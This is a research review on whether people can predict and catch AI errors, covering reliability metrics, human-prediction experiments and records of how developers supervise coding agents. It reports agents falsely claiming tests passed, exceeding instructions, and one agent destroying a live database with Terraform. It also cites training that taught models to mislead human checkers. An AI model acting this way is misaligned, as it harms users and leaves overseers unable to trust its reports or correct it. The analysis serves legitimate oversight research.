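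Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time on the same five tasks but get different scores. An agent that always solves the same three tasks and never the other two scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04. Someone overseeing the first agent can learn which two tasks to do personally. The second agent's results can't show this, because it fails equally often on every task.

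Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action between runs but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

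Paraphrasing made less difference to most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a completely different web search, and its later steps build on that search.

The gap between accuracy and reliability is real, but the researchers' reliability score exaggerates it somewhat. The score includes how well agents cope with broken tools and changed data formats. Most models were already close to the maximum on both, so about two ninths of the score had little room to rise. The consistency formula also gives low scores to agents with middling success rates. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% success on every task, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when success reaches 90%. Flat or falling consistency is therefore to be expected as agents move from usually failing to usually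 succeeding, but it still makes them hard to supervise.

Rabanser and colleagues note that greater accuracy guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect. They are right, but a consistency score must also rise well before then. An agent that succeeds in at least 95% of runs on every task has a consistency score of at least 0.81.

### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models.

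Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. Recent models generally did better than older ones on τ-bench, but they showed no noticeable improvement on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

On GAIA, setting aside the least confident answers raised the accuracy of the rest for most agents. On τ-bench, the same procedure was no better than chance for most of the models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained modestly from it. So discrimination improved on τ-bench, where it had been close to worthless, and stalled on GAIA, where it had been modestly useful. An overseer could not have relied on confidence to find most of the failures on either benchmark.

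### Random and systematic errors

An overseer needs different methods for an agent that always fails at the same thing and one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model at least 30 times on each question and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the correct one. Variance is the random part, how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

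If an agent passes a software test with probability *p*, its average squared error on that test is 1 − *p*. The systematic part is (1 − *p*)² and the random part is *p*(1 − *p*), so the random share of the error is *p*. An agent that passes 80% of the time has an error of 0.2, of which 0.04 is systematic and 0.16 is random. If an agent never passes, all of its error is systematic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that was random. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, although harder questions usually take longer reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a larger share of their error was random.

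The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share of error that was random fell as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The larger models were still more accurate on the hardest questions, but their systematic errors had shrunk faster than their random ones.

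A rising random share is therefore an ambiguous sign. An agent that used to fail a test every time and now passes it 60% of the time is much better at the task, but its failures are much harder to predict. By the arithmetic above, its random share has risen from 0 to 60%.

Overseers can expose random errors by repeating the task. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers to the same question reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers, so ten answers cut it to about a tenth. The systematic part didn't change. Averaging isn't possible for actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

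Agreement between runs can also mislead. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 200 questions and looked separately at the 36 hardest. In 61 cases, a model behaved the same way in every run on one of these hard questions, and in 52 of them it was consistently wrong. A high error rate was expected, because the study defined hard questions as those the models usually got wrong. With more lenient scoring, consistent behaviour was again a weak sign that the answer was correct, even on the hard questions.

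Other data suggest that much failure is systematic. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's tests in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. In the elementary exam, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in reliability to questions a model never got right in six attempts, and half to questions it sometimes got right.

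Even the systematic failures were hard to learn from. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one of them, and different models tended to fail on the same one. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three together accounted for 11. Human reviewers had judged that all four followed the same logic, but something about that variant makes language models in general fail. An overseer who asks a second AI model to check the first could easily get another wrong answer.

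### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that had been marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. For the three benchmarks built from published exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every time and found that the model had made real mistakes on only four.

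A faulty answer key is especially harmful to research on predictability because it turns a correct answer into an error that the model makes every time and with high confidence. Systematic errors then look more common than they are, and confidence looks less informative. After Ansari and colleagues corrected or removed the bad questions in one expert-written benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 79% and solved 91% of the questions at least once in four attempts, so about 60% of its remaining errors were on questions that it could sometimes solve.

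The problem may also grow as models improve, because faulty questions make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, after earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Calibration looked noticeably better on the clean tasks than on the full set. The researchers used all 165 GAIA questions, so undiscovered errors there could partly explain why discrimination seemed to stall.

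But faulty answer keys can't easily explain the low consistency, because a wrong key marks the same answer wrong every time. Consistency also didn't reliably improve when the researchers removed the flawed airline tasks. In the elementary exam, a second AI model flagged only about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct.

The choice of benchmark is harder to correct for. Twenty-six airline tasks and 165 research questions are a small sample of what agents do, and Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. The two benchmarks already give different results for discrimination and for how much reliability has improved, and a third might well differ from both.

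### Fewer harmful violations

Unpredictable failures would worry overseers less if they also did less damage. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents on τ-bench made changes that customers hadn't authorised, got payments wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of following company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and serious violations were rare.

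The researchers left this improvement out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. That was sensible, but it means their main finding of slow progress excludes one of the areas where progress was clearest.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read the records of each run and decided whether the agent had broken a rule. It was older and less capable than most of the agents it was judging. If stronger agents break rules in ways that are harder to spot, some of the apparent fall in violations could be due to GPT-4o missing more of them.

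## Experiments on people predicting and catching AI errors

An overseer has to predict an AI's errors when deciding which tasks to give it, and catch them when checking its work. Tests of models alone show where the models make errors, but to learn whether people can predict or catch those errors, researchers have to show people the models' answers.

### Guessing from one answer

Nobody can try an AI on every question before relying on it, so people try a few and guess about the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make this guess the human generalization function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it and a new question, and gives the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will get the new question right.

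In an online survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including chemistry, law and tracking which footballer plays in which position.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to the first didn't change people's minds about how it would do on the second. When people did revise their expectations, they did so fairly predictably. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, identified the pairs that changed people's minds much better than a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. It predicted that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, failing a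 basic question about colour lowers people's expectations of a model on complex chemistry, but answering it correctly barely raises them.

Inferring from a correct answer to a hard question that an easier one will also be answered correctly works less well for language models than for students. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but then failed at a sum with small whole numbers. People who had seen the economics answer had become more confident that the model would get the sum right. In a small follow-up on chemistry and logic questions, participants judged answers from both people and AI models without knowing which were which. Their expectations of a right answer were more often correct for the people than for the models.

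### When people choose the questions

One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question the other does, so it scores at least as well on any fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues prove that this need not hold when people choose the questions, because they may choose different ones for each model.

The proof takes one question that the dominant model gets wrong and another that the weaker model gets right. If people ask the dominant model only the first question and the weaker model only the second, the dominant model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. This works for any pair in which the dominant model makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one answer right. But the proof assumes that people choose questions as badly as possible, so it shows only that the reversal can happen.

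Vafa and colleagues also give a more lifelike example. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries both might correctly conclude that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the stronger one can do all mathematics.

Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model gets the 100 arithmetic questions and answers them all correctly. The stronger model gets all 300 and answers 200 correctly. Its accuracy in use is only 67%, but it answers 100 more questions correctly than the weaker model. If a right answer adds 1 to the user's total benefit and a wrong one subtracts *c*, the user gains 100 from the weaker model and 200 − 100*c* from the stronger one. The user is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does more harm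 than a right one does good.

### Were people more wrong about GPT-4?

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models on 500 pairs of questions, using a score that rises when people believe the model's right answers and doubt its wrong ones. Each question adds *b* to the total if the model gets it right and α(1 − *b*) if the model gets it wrong, where *b* is the person's belief that the model is right. They divided the total by the highest possible total to keep the score between 0 and 1. The weight α is larger when the stakes are higher. It would be 1 for a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for one who requires 99% confidence.

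| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 to 0.528 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 to 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 to 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 to 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest when errors mattered little and lowest when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for that is thin. GPT-4 ranks last only at the strictest setting, where all the models score within 0.013 of each other. The researchers also had to estimate the beliefs from BERT's predictions and survey averages. GPT-4 also ranked last at 99% under a different scoring formula, but that formula relied on the same kind of estimate.

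The high-stakes score also doesn't account for how often each model errs. With a weight of 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions a model got wrong, and dividing by the highest possible total removes any credit for having few of them. A score of 0.379 means roughly that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, the model with the highest score at this setting. In the formula for undetected errors, the score therefore reflects the share of errors missed but not the error rate. An error rate just 5% lower than Alpaca's would have more than made up for GPT-4's larger share of missed errors.

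There could still be a small real effect, because a better model gets more of the sample questions right, which raises people's expectations of it even on questions it will get wrong. However, these participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model, while regular users see hundreds, and all eight models are long obsolete. A more reliable finding is that, for every model, people put the chance of success at around 60% even on questions the model got wrong.

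### Learning a boundary, then losing it

People do much better with plenty of feedback. In Bansal and colleagues' production-line game, workers found out after every decision whether the machine had been right. When the machine's errors all fell within one describable group of objects, the share of workers choosing the best action reached 100% by the end.

Workers made two kinds of mistake while learning when the machine fails. If it fails on small circles, a worker who distrusts it on all small shapes rejects correct verdicts and loses 4 cents each time. A worker who distrusts it only on small red circles accepts wrong verdicts on small blue ones and loses 16 cents each time. The worker who took about 45 rounds to find the rule had learned about red and blue circles separately, then made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour didn't matter.

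Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update undermines such knowledge by its backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The worker in the earlier example earns 360 cents by rejecting the small circles, the 10 objects in every 100 that the machine gets wrong. An update fixes the circles but introduces errors on 5 large red squares. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, while compatibility is 85 out of 90, or 94%. A worker who keeps to the old rule now accepts 85 correct verdicts and 5 wrong ones, and earns 85 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 260 cents.

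Another update might also reach 95% by fixing the errors on half of the small circles without adding new ones. The worker who keeps to the old rule would still earn 360 cents. Developers can encourage this kind of update by penalising new errors during training on cases the old version handled correctly. The 260-cent worker will also recover with practice, provided that someone reports the errors on red squares, which happens immediately in the game but may take months in a hospital or law firm.

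### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The experiments on monitoring automation did not directly test what happens when the error rate stays the same and only the ease of recognising errors changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came close to such a test. In it, people checked answers that small language models gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that can in theory teach an AI to hide its failures.

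In a reading task, 35 people saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and never saw the same question twice.

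During training, the researchers used automatic stand-ins for human raters. For the reading task, one imitated people who had carefully judged similar arguments. Another imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For programming, the researchers had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

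| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judges | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both times. Its overall accuracy barely changed. The condition for a gain in accuracy to backfire implies that a model with this training would have to make 33% to 38% fewer errors to keep the number of undetected errors from rising.

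Complacency can't easily explain the result. Wen and colleagues' participants didn't know which version of the model they were judging, so they had no track record to rely on. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Training changed the cues that people could use to spot errors. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, or included invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence sounded relevant, such as economic statistics. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a participant wrote, but those from the trained model could pass all of the participant's tests.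 The trained model's code was also harder to read, so participants depended more on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the participant wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the damage came from what the training rewarded.

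The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests will learn to pass them. It is also barely statistically significant, with only ten participants. The reading results are stronger evidence because their training signals came from real people's judgements. However, all of the models were very small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. The experiment shows that training can remove cues, but because accuracy stayed flat, it doesn't show that gains in capability remove them.

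### Which flaws readers notice

Some flaws are much easier to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took AI-written explanations of moral judgements about 400 illustrated situations, left some intact and edited the rest to remove a necessary step, contradict an earlier one or invent a detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error.

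| Flaw in the explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers were about 4.5 times as likely to report an error in a contradictory explanation as in a sound one, but only 2.5 times as likely when a step was missing. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six AI models.

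If developers remove contradictions first, readers will catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws. At these rates, readers shown ten flawed explanations, five with a contradiction and five with a missing step, would catch 54% of the flaws and miss 4.6 on average. With the contradictions gone, they would catch only 39% of the remaining five and miss 3.0. As in the selection argument, readers look worse at checking even though fewer errors get past them.

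Readers who agreed with the AI's verdict reported fewer errors and trusted it more. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement discourages scrutiny. Finding an error could just as well have given people a reason to disagree, especially since everyone answered the question about errors first. That question may also have raised the catch rates, because people are rarely asked whether an explanation they are reading contains a mistake.

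In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent on Python tasks, a setting closer to a real job. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made automated checks fail, or had a silent defect that the checks missed. People readily found the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

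Some participants ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A log of their clicks and test runs would have made their oversight look better than it was. Coding agents now run tests themselves and keep working until the code passes, so silent defects, which those tests don't catch, probably make up a growing share of the defects that reach a person.

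Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described the opposite experience. This user said that seeing an AI cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking. Blatant errors can thus help people catch subtler ones, at least for a while.

Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, so it helps to look at mistakes a model made on its own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a sensible system would pass to a person. The model got most of them wrong. When people saw its two candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Seeing the candidates made people more accurate where the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit where it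 was wrong, which was on most of the questions.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. The researchers observed that people relied more on fluency and form as the tasks got denser. But they changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it's hard to tell whether density caused the shift.

### Experts who used an AI's advice well

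The experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors, but they also benefited from the AI. Twelve of them scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, first alone and then with access to the AI's scores and reasons. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's score, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

The experts were also more sceptical of the planted errors than of the AI's sound judgements. Given one of each, an expert would agree more with the sound judgement about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

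However, the conditions made errors easier to catch. The researchers told the experts to verify the AI's work rather than copy it, shifted each planted score by at least two points, and kept only errors that someone could confirm from the video. The improvement in scoring may also be somewhat overstated, because the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments.

### Varying only the quality of the AI

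None of these experiments gave people successive generations of a language model on the same task and compared how many errors they caught. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the closest experiment, which used a simpler kind of AI. In this field experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 applications for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the correct assessments were known.

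The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to get recommendations from a perfect algorithm, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no algorithm. Recruiters with an algorithm knew how accurate it was. All recruiters assessed 12 practice applications with feedback, then the remaining 32 without it.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate algorithm made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on each application, put in less effort and were more likely to follow the recommendation. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm got better at working with it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

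Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a worker can either accept the AI's advice or make a fixed effort to get the decision right. In a simplified version, suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the effort reduces the worker's payoff by 0.2. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worthwhile, and every decision ends up right. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, checking isn't worthwhile, so the worker accepts everything and 15% of the decisions are wrong. A perfect AI brings the error rate back to zero, so decisions are least accurate with the middle AI. A better AI can lead to more errors in this model because effort is all or nothing. In Lijo's model, where people can check a little less as the AI improves, undetected errors stay level over the same range.

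This is the best experimental evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but it reveals little about cues. The 85% algorithm was the best of those that some 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study, and the 75% one combined two mediocre entries. The weaker algorithm's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. The recruiters' lower effort suggests that attention mattered too, but the design can't separate the two explanations.

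In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins considers how much the lapse in attention reduced accuracy. The natural benchmark is the better algorithm used alone. Accepting all of its recommendations would have been right about 85% of the time. To beat that, recruiters with the weaker algorithm would have had to improve on its accuracy by more than ten percentage points through their own judgement. Unless they could, an employer would do better to use the stronger algorithm without recruiters.

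It also matters whether people who check less are misjudging the AI. Lijo describes an experiment in which consultants used a language model on a task that looked routine but that the model handled badly. They finished faster than consultants without it but were wrong more often. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have decided that careful checking wasn't worth the effort when so little was at stake. Lijo points out that researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying the stakes or telling people the error rate.

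Dell'Acqua told the recruiters the error rate, so overestimating the AI probably wasn't their main problem. But their incentives were weak. They charged $40.25 an hour on average and could earn an accuracy bonus of up to $20. If the bonus rose in proportion to the number of right decisions, correcting every mistake of the 85% accurate algorithm would have earned them about 9 cents more per application than accepting all its recommendations, which pays for about eight seconds of work at their hourly rate. An employer who wants more careful checking could raise that reward before resorting to a worse algorithm.

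## Records of how people supervise deployed AI agents

In most of the experiments in the previous section, people judged a finished answer. An AI agent also runs commands, edits files and sends messages over many steps, some of them irreversible. Most records of how people supervise agents come from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

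Users can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or let it finish and review the result. Approving each action gives the user a chance to prevent damage, but they see one command at a time with little context. Watching shows how the agent is going about the task, but the user has to notice trouble in time to interrupt. Reviewers can test the finished work, but some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in it.

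### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people used Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user switched this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

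The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it (3.5% to 5.2%). It's unclear whether the two studies disagree because their users differed or because they counted questions differently.

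The number of interruptions or questions doesn't measure how many errors were caught. According to Anthropic, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%).

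### Did attention move or fade?

Anthropic thinks experienced users now watch for trouble instead of approving every step. These users could also be paying less attention because failures have become rarer, like the people in the gauge experiments who stopped checking a computer that performed steadily.

The rise in interruptions seems to support Anthropic's view, but part of the rise may occur because users have switched approvals off. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, whereas someone who doesn't can stop it midway only by interrupting. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

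Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 100 turns and a new user catches 5 of them by interrupting. An experienced user catches 9 in the same number of turns. If the agent still makes 10 errors, the experienced user misses only 1. But if harder tasks have raised the agent's errors to 20, the experienced user misses 11 and catches a smaller share than the new user (45% instead of 50%).

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how many errors went unnoticed. They could recheck a random sample of accepted work, trace bugs that were fixed later back to the sessions that introduced them, or plant errors and see who notices. They would also have to compare new and experienced users on similar tasks, and older and newer agents with the same users.

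Some data suggest that users' attention has moved to planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

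*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to look less closely at approval requests and didn't report using more safeguards to compensate. The data are self-reported and the correlations were modest. Still, if these developers had shifted their attention to other kinds of oversight, we might expect them to report more safeguards.

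Baumann and colleagues come closer to counting undetected errors, because they ran a security scanner on the code that developers had accepted. The scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, and 0.15 where person and agent had both contributed. Yet users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in both cases, so how often people correct an agent is a poor guide to what they let through. The comparison can't show that lighter supervision caused the difference, since the projects may have differed and scanners raise false alarms.

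Watching may also become impractical as people run more agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, including by OpenAI's own workers. A summary of the paper reports that 28.6% of these workers regularly oversaw five or more agents at a time. The top 1% ran at least 71 hours of agent work a day. Over a ten-hour working day, that averages about seven agents at once, so these people can at best sample what their agents are doing.

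### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep getting requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reported that users accepted 93% of requests, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

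A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made things worse, but most testers missed the command even when fresh. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers on real projects may be more careful.

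Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an AI model that checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how the two kinds of check overlapped:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, though the 5% figure rests on six refusals, too few to say how much harder. If the pattern holds, people who back up a better automatic check will catch a smaller share of the dangers that reach them, but far fewer dangers will reach them. Auto mode alone let through 116 commands, while the testers alone let through 910.

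Real mistakes may be harder to catch than these planted ones. Anthropic had earlier tested the automatic check on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

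In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The February figures therefore describe a form of supervision that is already being replaced.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and deploy agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging actions that arrive faster than they can read them, so they fall back on shortcuts and quick approvals. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose skill and know less about what is going on. If companies then train agents on tired users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired users accept.

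The evidence cited for lost skill comes mostly from people who use AI to do a task, not from people who supervise agents. It includes studies that link long-term use to weaker critical thinking, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. These findings don't show that programmers get worse at spotting dangerous commands. Programmers do worry about losing this skill. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 named losing their understanding of their own code as a leading concern, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review.

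The paper also gives evidence of misleading cues. People take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents can also conceal failures in their reports. All of this can mislead a fully skilled overseer on the first day, so it isn't evidence of lost skill. It also doesn't show that cues become more misleading as agents become more capable, because these studies don't compare how easily people spot the errors of weaker and stronger agents.

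An experiment could separate the two effects by showing new and long-serving overseers errors from an old agent and a new one. If long service erodes skill, the long-serving overseers should do worse with both agents than they did when they started. If the cues that reveal errors have weakened, both groups should do worse with the new agent than with the old one. The remedies differ too, since regular practice without AI could preserve skill but wouldn't make a well-hidden error easier to see.

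Anthropic's data suggest that users who lost expertise would be less able to recover when a session goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with an expert user ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with a novice. An expert here is someone who knows the subject of the task, whether or not they are a programmer. The comparison doesn't show whether users' expertise is declining.

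### How an agent deleted a live database

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment and records what it manages in a state file.

1. A set-up mistake on a new laptop confused the tools about which equipment was real and which was safe to delete, according to Fortune (2026).
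2. Terraform can list its intended changes before making them. In a passage quoted in a forum discussion of his post, Grigorev says he let the agent run both steps instead of going through the list himself.
3. There were now duplicates to clean up. The agent obtained the state file, which also covered the school's website, and ran Terraform's "destroy" command.
4. The command wiped both sites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon helped him restore the data within about a day.

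Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he had the skill to recognise the danger. The task itself was a cue, because deleting live infrastructure is risky whoever does it, and Terraform's list of intended changes could have been another. The agent's behaviour was a weaker cue. Fortune reports that everything seemed normal at first, and Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

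This looks more like a failure to check than a disappearance of cues. The information was available somewhere he wasn't looking, as with the turned control wheel in the China Airlines accident. The agent's smooth progress may have given him less reason to look. Interrupting can also come too late once deletion starts. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another alleged accident with Claude Code.

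Agents' logs often contain warnings well before a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague for information. It renamed its account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, which would have left an overseer time to step in. But the AI model that searched the logs was given only failed runs. Successful runs may contain similar contradictions, so it's unclear how well they would work as a warning.

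### Failures that leave no record

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and counted a failure only if the user objected to it in the chat. Such failures became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. The agents may have failed less often, or users may have noticed fewer of the failures. A larger share of the later sessions also took place on the command line, where users objected to 0.051 failures per turn, compared with 0.132 inside code editors.

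False progress reports, such as a claim that tests had passed when they hadn't, made up a growing share of the failures. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either kind of session, so a change in the mix of the two kinds may explain it. A real increase would be a bad sign, because someone who returns to an unattended agent often starts with its report. The data also include only the false reports that users noticed, because a session looks like a success when the user believes the report.

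Companies hold the largest sets of records, and they report on their own products. Anthropic uses Claude to classify sessions that its researchers mostly can't read for privacy reasons, and its August figures support auto mode, a feature it was promoting. Among sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those approved manually contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't give the overall rate of harm for either mode. Willison (2026), an outside developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but asks for more independent confirmation of its security.

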